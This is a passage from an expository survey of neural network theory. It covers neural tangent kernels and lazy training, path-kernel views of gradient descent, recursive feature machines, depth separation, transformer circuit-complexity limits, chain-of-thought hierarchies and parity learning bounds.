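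The kernel also stays nearly constant during training, because each weight moves very little. Changing one weight by a small amount changes the output by about $1/\sqrt m$ times that amount. If the weights of all $m$ units move by about $1/\sqrt m$ in the helpful direction, their effects add up to $m \times \frac{1}{\sqrt m} \times \frac{1}{\sqrt m} = 1$. With 10,000 units, the output can change by 1 while a typical weight moves by only 0.01 from a starting size of about 1.

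Jacot and colleagues proved that, in fully connected networks of any depth with smooth nonlinearities, the kernel approaches a fixed formula as the layers become infinitely wide. The formula depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the initial weights, and the kernel keeps that form throughout training. In their experiments with four-layer networks, 200 training steps noticeably increased the kernel of a network with 500 units per layer but hardly changed that of a network with 10,000 units per layer.

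The kernel description is about as complete an account of a trained network as anyone has, and it leaves almost nothing to explain about a single unit. Jacot and colleagues note that the change in each hidden unit's activation shrinks toward zero as the width $m$ grows, although the combined change remains large enough for the lower layers to contribute to learning. Each unit therefore responds to an input essentially as it did with its random starting weights. It also supplies only about $1/m$ of the kernel, so deleting it would have no noticeable effect.

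### How output scale decides whether units learn features

Making a network wide is only one way to keep its kernel fixed during training. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) showed in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* that the kernel stays fixed because of the scale of the model's output, and that almost any model can train this way. They called this lazy training.

A model with a single weight $w$ shows the effect. Its output is $\alpha(w^2 - 1)$, which starts at 0 because $w$ starts at 1, and the target is 1. The tangent kernel is the squared derivative, $4\alpha^2w^2$. If $\alpha = 1$, the weight has to grow to $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.41$ to reach the target, which doubles the kernel, so a linear approximation is poor. If $\alpha = 100$, the weight only has to grow to 1.005, which increases the kernel by 1%, so a linear approximation is very accurate.

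More generally, if a model's output starts at zero and we multiply it by $\alpha$ and rescale the loss to match, the distance the weights move in a given training time shrinks in proportion to $1/\alpha$. A small $\alpha$ makes the weights move a long way, which puts the network in the feature-learning regime.

Chizat and colleagues demonstrated both regimes by training a student network to reproduce the outputs of a smaller, fixed teacher network with three hidden units. In a two-dimensional version, the student had 20 units and was trained on 15 examples. When its initial weights were small, its units turned during training until they lined up with the teacher's three units. When its initial weights were large, which scales up the output, the units hardly moved. The student fitted the 15 examples almost perfectly in both cases.

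The difference appeared on new inputs. With 100 input variables, 1,000 examples and 50 student units, the test error rose with the size of the initial weights until it levelled off at the error of the linearised model. Simon and colleagues repeated the two-dimensional demonstration with a 200-unit student and an explicit output multiplier. When the multiplier was 0.1, the student's weights grew and clustered around the teacher's directions. When it was 30, the weights barely moved, even though the loss fell.

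In the feature-learning regime, a student unit therefore detects one of the three directions that the teacher uses. Units in the lazy regime have no such description, because the fit is spread across many small adjustments to random units. Even in the feature-learning regime, describing a unit this way depends on knowing the teacher. For photographs or text, nobody has a list of the true directions to check the units against.

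### How much a fixed kernel loses on images

Chizat and colleagues also tested whether lazy training could explain the success of deep networks on images. They widened two standard convolutional networks, VGG-11 and ResNet, and trained them on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They trained each network both normally and with its output multiplied by ten million, which made training effectively linear. They also quoted results for two methods that train only a linear classifier on fixed features.

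| Method | Features adapt to the task? | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, normal training | Yes | 91.0% |
| VGG-11, normal training | Yes | 89.7% |
| Random features | No | 84.2% |
| Hand-designed features | No | 82.3% |
| VGG-11, linearised | No | 61.7% |
| ResNet, linearised | No | 56.7% |

The linearised networks lost about 30 percentage points, but this overstates the disadvantage of a fixed kernel, because they reached only 61.0% and 55.0% on their own training images and so had not finished fitting the data. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to a badly conditioned problem, in which some eigenvalues are so small that gradient descent makes almost no progress in the corresponding directions. They mention a specially designed linearised network that avoided this difficulty and reached 77.4%. The fairest comparison may be with the best fixed features, which came within 7 points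 of the ResNet without using artificially varied training images, but still made nearly twice as many errors.

In the same experiment, Chizat and colleagues measured the share of rectified linear units that were active on the same inputs after training as before it. In the linearised networks, the share was 100%. These units still responded to whatever their random initial weights had picked out, so it would not be useful to ask what a given unit had learned to detect.

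Lazy training may still describe fine-tuning well. Developers often fine-tune a language model by training it further on a smaller set of examples. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that this happens in a nearly linear regime. The kernel then comes from the trained weights instead of random ones, so it already includes the features the model learned earlier.

### Is every trained network a kernel machine?

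Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, made a much broader claim, which covers networks of any width whose weights move any distance. The argument starts from the exact equation above and adds up the changes over the whole of training. For a general loss $\ell$, the result is

$$f(x) = f_0(x) - \sum_{i=1}^{n}\int K_t(x,x_i)\,\ell_i'(t)\,dt$$

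where $\ell_i'(t)$ is the derivative of the loss on example $i$ with respect to the network's output at time $t$. Domingos then defines the path kernel as the tangent kernel accumulated along the path that the weights took:

$$K^{\text{path}}(x,z) = \int K_t(x,z)\,dt$$

Multiplying and dividing each term by the path kernel puts the prediction in a familiar form:

$$f(x) = f_0(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i(x)\,K^{\text{path}}(x,x_i)$$

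Domingos concluded from this that a network's weights are easier to interpret than people thought, because they are a superposition of the training examples, each represented by its gradient. He also concluded that deep learning may not discover new representations of data, since it relies on the gradients of a function that a person specified in advance.

In an ordinary kernel machine the coefficients are constants, but here $a_i(x)$ changes with the input, as Domingos acknowledges in a remark after the proof. This matters because if the coefficients can depend on $x$ without restriction, a sum of this form can equal any function wherever the kernel is not zero, so the form alone does not limit which functions the network can compute there. The representer theorem and the error formula of the previous section also both need a kernel that is fixed before the labels are known.

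Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, find the coefficients hard to interpret for the same reason, and prefer to stop before the final division. They point out that the proof shows the network's rate of change at each moment to be exactly a kernel machine. The finished network is the sum of a long series of different kernel machines.

The path kernel also gives little help in predicting what a network will do before training, because computing it requires the gradients for the training examples and the new input at every stage of a completed run. The infinite-width NTK can be computed before training. And the path kernel does not show that representations stay the same. Two images may have unrelated gradients at the start of training and similar ones at the end, and that change is one of the things people mean by feature learning.

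Real gradient descent takes finite steps, and *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2023) found that the steps used in practice are large enough to cause significant errors in the original formula. The paper corrects this with a kernel that keeps each training example's gradient fixed during a step but lets the new input's gradient vary along the straight line between the old and new weights. Summing over the steps reproduces the network's output to within the computer's numerical precision.

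Bell and colleagues also removed the variable coefficients for classifiers that output log-probabilities. The usual loss for these classifiers is minus the log-probability of the correct class. Its derivative with respect to that output is always $-1$, so the coefficients stay constant and all the steps combine into a single kernel. However, this kernel treats training inputs and new inputs differently, so the formula can give discontinuous outputs. The exact result still requires a record of the whole training run. It also requires the untrained network to give the same output for every input, which the researchers arranged by setting its final layer to zero.

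By 2026 the approach covered most common training methods. *An Interpolation Perspective on Neural Network Generalization* (Morel, 2026) presents versions for random batches of examples, momentum and the widely used Adam optimiser, with further terms for the curvature of the loss and the randomness of the batches. Morel calls the resulting prediction a trajectory-dependent interpolation of the training data.

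This view is most informative about where a network will struggle. After a network was trained on the handwritten digits 0 to 4, its gradients for those digits formed separate clusters, but its gradients for the unseen digits 5 to 9 did not. In another test, a network classified 77 of 100 printed digits correctly and mistook four of the ten printed 6s for 5s. Courtois and colleagues similarly found that the kernel explained predictions well on simple tasks. On a harder one, recovering a shape from its outline, it helped explain why the network failed on shapes unlike those in its training set.

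### From a sum over examples to data attribution

The path formula assigns each training example a share of every prediction, so it is a natural starting point for data attribution, the task of identifying the training examples responsible for a particular output. Simon and colleagues list data attribution among the practical methods that theory has helped motivate.

An example's share of the sum can differ from the effect of removing it from the training set. Suppose a model has one weight, $f(x) = wx$, that starts at $w = 0$, and its training set contains the example $x = 1$, $y = 2$ twice. Training ends at $w = 2$, and each copy contributes half of every prediction. If we delete one copy and train again, the remaining copy still brings the weight to 2, so the predictions don't change.

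Large training sets contain many near-duplicates, so this difficulty arises in practice. The direct test of an attribution method is to remove the examples it ranks highest, retrain the network and see whether the output changes as predicted. Even an exact path formula can fail this test, because removing examples also changes the path that training takes.

Attribution to examples also doesn't explain individual units. The inner product of two gradients is a sum over all the weights, so we could divide each example's share among the units. This would show how strongly each unit took part in the update, but not which property of the input activates it.

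### A task that a fixed kernel cannot learn cheaply

Sparse parity shows what a fixed kernel lacks more clearly than photographs do, and it extends the XOR problem from the earlier sections. Each input consists of 50 bits, each equal to $+1$ or $-1$. The label is the product of three of them, for example $y = x_4 x_{17} x_{32}$, and the learner is not given their positions.

There are

$$\binom{50}{3} = \frac{50\cdot 49\cdot 48}{6} = 19{,}600$$

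possible targets. Any two of them are orthogonal, meaning that their product averages to zero over all inputs. Multiplying $x_1x_2x_3$ by $x_1x_2x_4$, for instance, leaves $x_3x_4$, which is $+1$ exactly half of the time.

A kernel machine with $n$ training examples can only output combinations of the $n$ functions $K(\cdot, x_i)$. These depend on the inputs and not on the labels, so they are the same whichever three bits matter. They span a space of at most $n$ dimensions, which has to serve all 19,600 targets. Because the targets are orthogonal and have length 1, the fractions of them that fit inside the space add up to at most $n$. The mean squared error, averaged over the targets, therefore satisfies

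$$\text{average error} \ge 1 - \frac{n}{19{,}600}$$

Always answering 0 gives an error of 1. With 1,960 examples, the average error is still at least 0.9, and reducing it to 0.1 takes at least 17,640 examples. This limit comes from the budget described in the previous section, which is split equally among thousands of patterns. A kernel designed around the right three bits would avoid the limit, but choosing it requires already knowing which three bits matter.

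The task does not need that much data in principle. A wrong set of three bits gives the correct label for a random example half the time, so it fits 30 random examples with probability about one in a billion. The chance that any of the 19,599 wrong sets fits all 30 is less than 1 in 50,000. Trying every set would therefore find the answer, although the number of sets grows quickly with $k$, the number of relevant bits.

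A very small network can compute the target once it has found the bits. If $s$ is the sum of the three relevant bits, their product is

$$y = -1 + \max(0, s+3) - 2\max(0, s+1) + 2\max(0, s-1)$$

This gives the correct values, $-1$, $1$, $-1$ and $1$, when $s$ is $-3$, $-1$, $1$ and $3$. Three hidden units are enough, and we can tell what they do from their weights, which are zero on the other 47 bits.

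Gradient descent can find the relevant bits because a unit's weights can move toward them. Take a unit that adds all 50 bits equally and has a bias of $-7$, so that it is active on about one input in six. If the network's output starts near zero, the first step changes the unit's weight on bit $i$ in proportion to the average of $y x_i$ over the inputs that activate the unit. For a relevant bit, $y x_i$ is the product of the other two relevant bits. When the unit is active, most bits are $+1$, so these two agree slightly more often than not, and the average is 0.031. For an irrelevant bit, $y x_i$ is a product of four bits, and its average is only $-0.0013$. The first step therefore changes the relevant weights more than 20 times as much as the irrelevant ones.

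These averages are over all possible inputs. Estimated from 5,000 examples, each would have a random error of about 0.035, too large for one step to reliably single out the three bits for one unit. The advantage over a fixed kernel comes from how the two methods scale with the number of input bits, $d$. The pull weakens roughly as $1/d$, so the number of examples needed to detect it grows roughly as $d^2$, while the number of targets that a fixed kernel must cover grows as $d^3$.

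Training does succeed on such tasks. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) uses sparse parity as one test of grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but generalises only much later. With ordinary training, the network generalised from all ten random starting points. Simon and colleagues also cite proofs that feature-learning networks need fewer examples than kernel methods to learn a related family of targets that depend on only a few directions in a high-dimensional input.

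### Kernel machines that learn features

If kernel machines fall short because their kernel is fixed, one remedy is to let it adapt. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues developed a method for this from a pattern they noticed in trained networks (*Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, 2022).

The method measures which changes to the input affect a predictor's output. At each training example, take the gradient of the output with respect to the input, multiply it by its own transpose to form a matrix, and average over the examples:

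$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x f(x_i)\,\nabla_x f(x_i)^{\top}$$

This matrix is the average gradient outer product (AGOP). Its diagonal entries measure how sensitive the output is to each input variable, and its leading eigenvectors give the combinations of variables to which the output is most sensitive. For the parity $x_1x_2x_3$, the gradient is $(x_2x_3,\ x_1x_3,\ x_1x_2,\ 0,\ \dots,\ 0)$. The squares of the first three entries always equal 1 and their cross-products average to zero, so $G$ has ones on the diagonal for the three relevant bits and zeros everywhere else.

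Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed that each layer of a trained network contains a copy of this matrix. If $W$ is the layer's weight matrix, their neural feature ansatz is

$$W^\top W \propto G$$

where $G$ uses the gradient with respect to that layer's input. They trained networks with five hidden layers of 1,024 units on 121 classification tasks and compared the two sides. The median correlation was above 0.85. For four tasks on photographs of faces, such as recognising a smile or a necktie, the correlation in the first layer was between 0.970 and 0.998. The researchers proved the relation in several restricted settings, for example when only one layer trains and its weights start at zero. Simon and colleagues describe it as heuristic and inexact, though often strikingly accurate, and say that the theoretical explanations are still partial.

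The matrix can reveal an unwanted shortcut without anyone examining individual units. One network detected lipstick in photographs with 90.79% accuracy, but $G$ showed that it relied mainly on the eyes. Replacing the lips in every test photograph with those of one person reduced accuracy by only 3.66 points. Replacing the eyes reduced it by 27.22 points, to slightly better than chance.

A large entry in $G$ can still belong to a variable that only cancels noise. The gradient of a linear classifier is $w$ everywhere, so $G = ww^\top$. The heartbeat sensor from the previous section therefore gets the same score as the sensor that picks up the brain signal.

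The AGOP also leaves the individual units undetermined. The product $W^\top W$ is a sum over all the units in a layer, and different units can give the same sum. For example, if two units have weights $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, each depends on one input variable, and if they have weights $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, each depends on a mixture of both, but $W^\top W$ is the identity matrix in either case. We can therefore work out from $W^\top W$ which directions the layer amplifies, but not whether any unit responds to a single recognisable property.

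Since the AGOP needs only a predictor and its gradients, it works for kernel machines too. A recursive feature machine (RFM) starts with an ordinary kernel, such as $K_M(x,z) = \exp(-\gamma\|x-z\|_M)$, where

$$\|x-z\|_M^2 = (x-z)^\top M (x-z)$$

and $M$ is at first the identity matrix. The algorithm fits the kernel machine, computes its AGOP, sets $M$ equal to the result, and repeats. Differences between inputs then count for more in the directions that affect the output and for less in the others.

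In one test, the training set contained 500 images of aeroplanes and 53 of trucks, each with a small star in the corner whose colour indicated the class. The RFM fitted every training image from the first round, but its accuracy on new images rose from 55.8% to 100% as $M$ came to emphasise the star. The accuracy of a neural network trained on the same images rose from about 80% to 99.38% long after it had fitted nearly all of its training set. On 12 tasks with photographs of faces, the leading eigenvector of $M$ had a correlation above 0.99 with that of a network's first layer, even though the RFM has no hidden units.

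The methods ranked differently on the 121 classification tasks, which use tabular data, than on CIFAR-10's images. The RFM averaged 85.37% accuracy, compared with 83.76% for the same kernel without feature learning, 82.70% for an NTK and 79.37% for neural networks. Feature learning improved the kernel machine, but even the fixed kernels beat the networks. A fixed kernel can therefore perform well on other kinds of data even though it is a poor model of what deep networks do on images.

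*xRFM* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) addresses a weakness of the original algorithm, which learns one matrix $M$ for all inputs. In a constructed example, the target depends on $x_1$, $x_3$ and $x_5$ when $x_0$ is positive, and on $x_9$, $x_{11}$ and $x_{13}$ otherwise. An ordinary RFM would identify all seven variables as relevant but miss that the sign of $x_0$ determines which of the others matter. xRFM first splits the data along the most influential direction, here $x_0$, and then trains a separate RFM on each part, which recovers the correct variables for each case. It performed best overall of 32 methods on a benchmark of 100 regression datasets and ranked third on the benchmark's classification tasks.

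Theorists have begun to explain why the repetition works. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) studies targets that depend on only a few input directions. The first kernel fit captures mainly the simplest part of such a target, but its AGOP can already reveal all the relevant directions, and the next round amplifies them. Three-bit parity is hard for this mechanism because it has no simpler part for the first fit to capture. *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026) follows the matrix $M$ from round to round in a linear version of the algorithm. The paper also lists recent applications of RFMs, including monitoring and steering AI models.

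RFMs still do not fully match neural networks. *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) modifies the algorithm to close a gap with networks on mathematical tasks with corrupted data, and *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (2026) argues that RFMs generalise only when the training data break certain symmetries. The original RFM also learns only a rescaling of the raw input, which corresponds to a network's first layer. Radhakrishnan and colleagues left open what the deeper layers add and on which tasks they help.

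## What can deep networks compute and learn, and what can they not?

A network with enough units can approximate any continuous function, so hardly any task is beyond networks in general. The useful limits are on what networks of a given size or depth can compute, and on what gradient descent can find. Mathematicians have proved some of these limits, while others depend on unproven conjectures about computation.

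### What universal approximation guarantees

Take a network with $d$ input variables and one hidden layer of $N$ units:

$$g(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{N} a_k\, \sigma(w_k \cdot x + b_k)$$

Suppose the nonlinearity $\sigma$ is continuous and not a polynomial. Then for every continuous function $f$ on the cube $[-1,1]^d$ and every $\varepsilon > 0$, some choice of $N$ and the weights gives $|f(x) - g(x)| < \varepsilon$ for every $x$ in the cube. Polynomial nonlinearities fail because they limit the degree of $g$. If $\sigma$ is cubic, for example, $g$ is a polynomial of degree three or less, however many units the network has.

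The theorem is easy to see for a network with one input variable and rectified linear units. Each unit adds one corner to the graph of $g$, so the network can follow a curve with straight pieces. If the curve's slope never exceeds 1 in absolute value, corners spaced 0.02 apart keep the error within 0.01, so about 50 units are enough for an interval of length 1.

The theorem leaves open how large $N$ must be. Dividing a ten-dimensional cube just as finely, with 50 steps along each side, gives $50^{10}$ cells, or about $10^{17}$. The theorem also doesn't show that training will find the right weights, or that a network fitting its training examples will be close to $f$ elsewhere. Gaussian kernel machines are universal approximators too, so this property cannot explain why deep networks do better on images.

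### How depth can save exponentially many units

The tent map shows that depth can reduce the number of units enormously. It takes two rectified linear units:

$$T(x) = 2\max(0, x) - 4\max\left(0, x - \tfrac12\right)$$

As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, $T(x)$ rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. After $k$ applications of $T$, the graph is a zigzag with $2^k$ straight pieces. Each extra application doubles the number of pieces because $T(x)$ covers the whole interval as $x$ goes from 0 to $\tfrac12$, and again in reverse as $x$ goes from $\tfrac12$ to 1. The previous zigzag therefore appears twice, at half the width.

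A deep network can compute this zigzag with two units per layer, since each layer applies $T$ to the result of the layer before. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit adds at most one corner, so $N$ units give at most $N + 1$ pieces. The zigzag has $2^k$ pieces, so such a network needs at least $2^k - 1$ units. For $k = 10$, the deep network uses 20 units, while the network with one hidden layer needs at least 1,023. For $k = 20$, the deep network uses 40 and the other needs at least 1,048,575.

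With $k = 10$, a one-layer network needs at least 1,023 units even to approximate the zigzag with a worst-case error below $\tfrac12$. The zigzag crosses the height $\tfrac12$ a total of 1,024 times, and any function that always stays within less than $\tfrac12$ of it must cross that height at least as often. A straight piece can cross only once, so the network needs at least 1,024 pieces, which takes at least 1,023 units. With fewer units, its worst-case error is no better than that of answering $\tfrac12$ every time.

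In 2015, Telgarsky used functions of this kind to prove that depth can help a great deal. But the zigzag swings between 0 and 1 every time $x$ changes by a thousandth, and few practical quantities vary that rapidly.

### Functions built from functions of few variables

Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), in *Why and When Can Deep*, looked for a broader class of functions on which depth pays. Their main example combines eight variables in pairs:

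$$f = h_7\Big(h_5\big(h_1(x_1,x_2),\, h_2(x_3,x_4)\big),\; h_6\big(h_3(x_5,x_6),\, h_4(x_7,x_8)\big)\Big)$$

Each $h$ depends on only two variables. If the functions have $m$ bounded derivatives, the number of units needed to approximate $f$ to within $\varepsilon$ grows as

$$N_{\text{shallow}} \sim \varepsilon^{-d/m}, \qquad N_{\text{deep}} \sim (d-1)\,\varepsilon^{-2/m}$$

and the number of parameters grows with $\varepsilon$ at the same rates. For $m = 1$ these are $\varepsilon^{-d}$ and $(d-1)\varepsilon^{-2}$. With eight variables and an error of 0.1, and ignoring constant factors, a shallow network needs 100 million units and a deep one needs 700.

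The proof approximates each $h$ with its own small network and connects these networks in the same tree. Each $h$ is a function of two variables, so approximating it takes about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ units, and there are $d - 1$ such functions. Because each $h$ has a limited slope, it magnifies errors in its inputs by at most a constant factor. The total number of units therefore depends on how many variables each $h$ takes, and no longer grows exponentially with the number that the whole function takes.

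The shallow figure is the best possible for general functions of $d$ variables. Poggio and colleagues also apply it to compositional functions, because a shallow architecture cannot reflect their structure. But shallow networks can compute some compositional functions with few units. For example, the sum $s$ of all eight variables fits the tree above, and two units in one layer can compute it as $\max(0, s) - \max(0, -s)$.

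### Is compositional structure the general explanation?

A function is compositionally sparse if it can be computed by combining a moderate number of simpler functions, each with few variables. In *How Deep Sparse Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality*, Poggio (2023) argues that nearly all functions of practical interest are compositionally sparse, because every efficiently computable function is. If a program's running time is polynomial in $d$, a circuit with polynomially many logic gates can compute the same function. A tree of two-input gates can replace any gate with more inputs, so the whole circuit is a composition of functions of two variables. For real-valued functions with limited slope, Poggio first rounds the values to finitely many digits.

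*Position* (2025) combines this with the approximation theorem to conclude that deep, sparsely connected networks can approximate any efficiently computable function with a number of parameters polynomial in $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$. On this view, deep networks do not need exponentially many parameters because the tasks people give them can be computed in a reasonable time.

In 2016 Poggio and colleagues thought the guarantee applied, for practical purposes, only to convolutional networks, whose units each take inputs from a small neighbourhood. Later theorems are less restrictive. *New Approximation Results and Optimal Estimation for Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks* (2025) shows that, for fully connected networks, how fast the error falls depends on the largest number of variables in any constituent function, not on the total number of input variables. In *Learning Sparse Compositional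 Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks*, Huang, Rosasco and Fiorito (2026) derive error bounds for networks whose weights are limited in overall size.

Poggio raises some of the main difficulties with the explanation. Training seems to need an architecture that already reflects the function's structure, at least approximately. Experiments suggest that densely connected networks don't find that structure when trained with the usual penalty on squared weights. For transformers, Poggio conjectures that attention selects the relevant inputs for each computation, but expects that some sparse functions will remain hard for them to learn. The case for depth also depends on requiring a method that constructs the approximation from values of the target function. Without that requirement, some bounds avoid the curse of dimensionality even for shallow networks.

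Another objection is that the class of compositionally sparse functions is too broad to explain learning. Encryption functions belong to it because they are easy to compute with the key, but their designers choose them so that examples reveal almost nothing about the key. Compositional sparsity therefore explains why a network of manageable size can exist for a task, but not why training finds one for recognising faces and fails to find one for breaking a good cipher.

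### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of activations for each one. In each layer, attention gives every token a weighted average of information from other tokens, and a small network of ordinary units then processes each token separately. One pass through the layers produces one new token.

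The number of layers stays the same however long the text is, so theorists compare a forward pass with a logic circuit of fixed depth whose gates may each have any number of inputs. The class AC⁰ contains the problems that such circuits can solve with a number of AND, OR and NOT gates that is polynomial in the input's length. TC⁰ also allows majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. TC⁰ circuits can compute majority and parity (whether the number of 1s is odd), which AC⁰ circuits cannot.

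*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys how the limit depends on numerical precision. One pass can solve only problems in AC⁰ if the number of bits per value is fixed, and only problems in TC⁰ if it is proportional to $\log n$, where $n$ is the length of the text. Precision matters because averaging evenly over $n$ positions gives each one a weight of $1/n$, which rounds to zero if $n$ is large and the number of bits is fixed. About 20 bits are enough to distinguish a million positions. Theorists prove the limits by replacing each arithmetic operation with a small circuit, using majority gates for the averages. Since the number of layers is fixed, the depth of the combined circuit is fixed too.

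The limits are tight if the vectors may grow polynomially with $n$, because transformers with these two levels of precision can then solve every problem in AC⁰ and TC⁰ respectively.

Ordinary tasks outside TC⁰ are harder to name. The usual candidate is following a long series of rearrangements, such as the swaps in a shell game, and reporting the final order. Circuits whose depth grows as $\log n$, which define the class NC¹, can do this, and most theorists think that TC⁰ circuits cannot. Nobody has proved this, so *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) has to assume that the two classes differ. It is even unknown whether TC⁰ contains every problem solvable in polynomial time.

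Some limits on transformers can be proved without the conjecture. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can simulate one pass over $n$ tokens in roughly $n^2$ steps if the transformer's size is fixed. A single pass therefore cannot solve a problem that provably takes $n^3$ steps. No one has proved that one pass fails on tasks like following rearrangements, which take little total work but seem to require doing it in sequence.

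The same state-tracking paper reports that GDN, a recurrent architecture that updates a running summary as it reads each token, avoids this difficulty and can follow any finite set of states with fixed precision.

### How intermediate steps lift the limit

A language model can write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next pass, so a chain of $T$ tokens gives $T$ passes in sequence. Kolaitis and Sengupta collect results on how much this helps:

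| Intermediate tokens for an input of length $n$ | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None, or about $\log n$ | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About $n$ | Every linear-time problem, and nothing beyond roughly quadratic time |
| Any polynomial number | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| No limit | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

The results in all four rows assume about $\log n$ bits of precision. Those in the middle two also assume that attention averages evenly over the highest-scoring positions, which simplifies what real models do.

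The proofs for the longer chains show how a transformer could imitate a Turing machine, which moves along a tape and changes one symbol at a time. Each token the transformer writes records one step of the machine. To find the next step, the transformer adds up the past movements to work out the machine's position, finds the most recent time it was there, and looks up the symbol written then. Transformers are therefore Turing complete, meaning that with suitable weights and unlimited steps they could run any program, though a particular trained model may fall far short of this.

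Transformers can solve more problems when they are allowed a longer chain of thought. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that raising the limit from $r(n)$ tokens to $r(n)^{1+\varepsilon}$, where $r(n) \ge n$ and $\varepsilon > 0$, always lets a transformer solve some new problem. For example, there are problems that a transformer can solve with $n^{1.01}$ tokens but not with $n$.

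Comparing transformers with Turing machines had already shown that a much longer chain of thought lets a transformer solve more problems. Le and colleagues proved that a slightly longer chain does too, by assuming the opposite and deriving a contradiction. Padding an input with blank symbols makes it longer, so the same number of steps becomes smaller relative to the input's length. They used this to show that if one small increase added no power, neither would the next, nor the one after it. Enough of these increases would make a much longer chain that added no power, which contradicts the known result. The theorem proves that some problems require the slightly longer chain, but it doesn't identify a practical one.

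*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested how much intermediate steps help small transformers. The task was to combine a sequence of rearrangements of five objects, each drawn from a set of 60 called $A_5$. Models that wrote the running result after every rearrangement were right every time on sequences of up to 128 rearrangements. When filler, random tokens or a fixed template replaced the written results, accuracy fell to between 1.48% and 1.88%, close to the 1.67% expected from guessing among 60 possible answers. Filler gives a model more positions to compute in parallel, but it doesn't carry any result from one pass to the next.

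Other models had to answer without writing anything first, although they were trained on the correct running result at every position. Two-layer models could follow about 8 elements, four-layer models about 30, and eight-layer models about 110. The circuit theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, but these results show that small models can fail on quite short inputs.

The researchers also replaced the chains of thought of larger models on mathematics problems. Qwen3-32B's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, fell by 82 percentage points. The drop shows how much this model relies on its chain of thought. A different model might rely on it less, since nobody knows how many of these problems a single pass could solve in principle.

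### Why training can miss a solution that exists

Parity over all the input bits, which for two bits is XOR, is easy to represent. For 1,024 bits, a network can apply the tent map ten times to $s/1{,}024$, where $s$ is the number of 1s. The result is 0 if $s$ is even and 1 if it is odd, because the resulting zigzag has its low points at the even multiples of $1/1{,}024$ and its peaks at the odd ones. Each application takes two units, so twenty units are enough.

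Learning parity is much harder. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared the predictions of seven theories with the performance of trained transformers. On parity, the transformers failed to fit even their training examples. Several theories had predicted failure because, according to them, a transformer cannot represent parity for inputs of every length. But that limit doesn't explain why training failed on a finite set of examples, so the researchers think optimisation is the obstacle.

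Across the seven theories, predictions that a task would be hard were more accurate than predictions that it would be easy. Many of the "easy" predictions are based on solutions that theorists built by hand and that training may never find. Some "hard" predictions also failed. Theories in which each attention head attends to a single position predict that transformers cannot compute majority, yet Altabaa and colleagues trained transformers that computed it, even on inputs longer than those in training.

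He and colleagues found a similar gap between the solutions that exist and those that training finds. They replaced $A_5$ with another set of 60 elements, $A_4 \times \mathbb{Z}_5$, for which a shallow circuit can compute the exact result. On sequences of 128 elements, models without intermediate steps were right only a quarter of the time. The models computed the part of the answer that depends only on how often each element occurs, which left four possibilities, and chose among those at random.

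### What statistical queries show about parity

Statistical-query bounds help explain why gradient descent has difficulty learning parity. They apply to a learner that receives only averages over the data, such as the average of $y x_3$, each with an error of up to $\tau$. Gradient descent is similar, because each entry of the gradient is an average over examples.

Write the bits as $+1$ and $-1$, as for three-bit parity, but let the target $\chi_S(x)$ be the product of the bits in an unknown subset $S$ of any size. With $n$ bits there are $2^n$ possible targets, and any two are again uncorrelated. For any function $q(x)$ between $-1$ and $1$, the correlations with all the targets therefore obey

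$$\sum_S \Big(\text{average of } q(x)\,\chi_S(x)\Big)^2 = \text{average of } q(x)^2 \le 1$$

At most $1/\tau^2$ targets can have a correlation above $\tau$ with $q$. For every other target, an answer of 0 is accurate enough, so the learner learns only that the target is not in that group. Identifying the target can therefore take about $2^n \tau^2$ queries. With $\tau = 0.001$, this is about a billion for 50 bits and more than $10^{24}$ for 100 bits.

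The same equation describes the gradient if $q$ is the derivative of the network's output with respect to one weight. The part of the gradient that depends on the target is typically about $2^{-n/2}$ times the size of that derivative, or $3 \times 10^{-8}$ times for 50 bits, so the gradient is almost the same whichever target is correct. The three-bit parities in the previous section were easier because a suitably biased unit received a signal of 0.031.

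The examples contain enough information to find the subset. Each one gives a linear equation modulo 2, so a program can collect 60 random examples and solve for the subset by elimination. The chance that 60 examples leave more than one possible answer is less than 1 in 1,000. The bound does not apply to elimination, which uses exact labels for individual examples instead of approximate averages.

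The bound applies to the family of parities as a whole. It doesn't rule out a network learning the one parity that uses every bit, because a designer could start the network's weights at the solution. Ordinary random weights give no such advantage, so the bound is a plausible but unproven explanation of the failures that Altabaa and colleagues observed.

Intermediate steps can also make parity easier to learn. If the training examples include the running parity after each bit, each step is the XOR of the previous parity and the next bit.

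### Why no method learns everything

The no-free-lunch theorem applies to every learning method, including linear classifiers and kernel machines. Suppose every way of labelling the possible inputs with 0 or 1 is equally likely. After a learner has seen some of the labels, half of the labellings that fit them assign 1 to any given unseen input and half assign 0. Whatever the learner predicts for that input, it will be right half the time on average.

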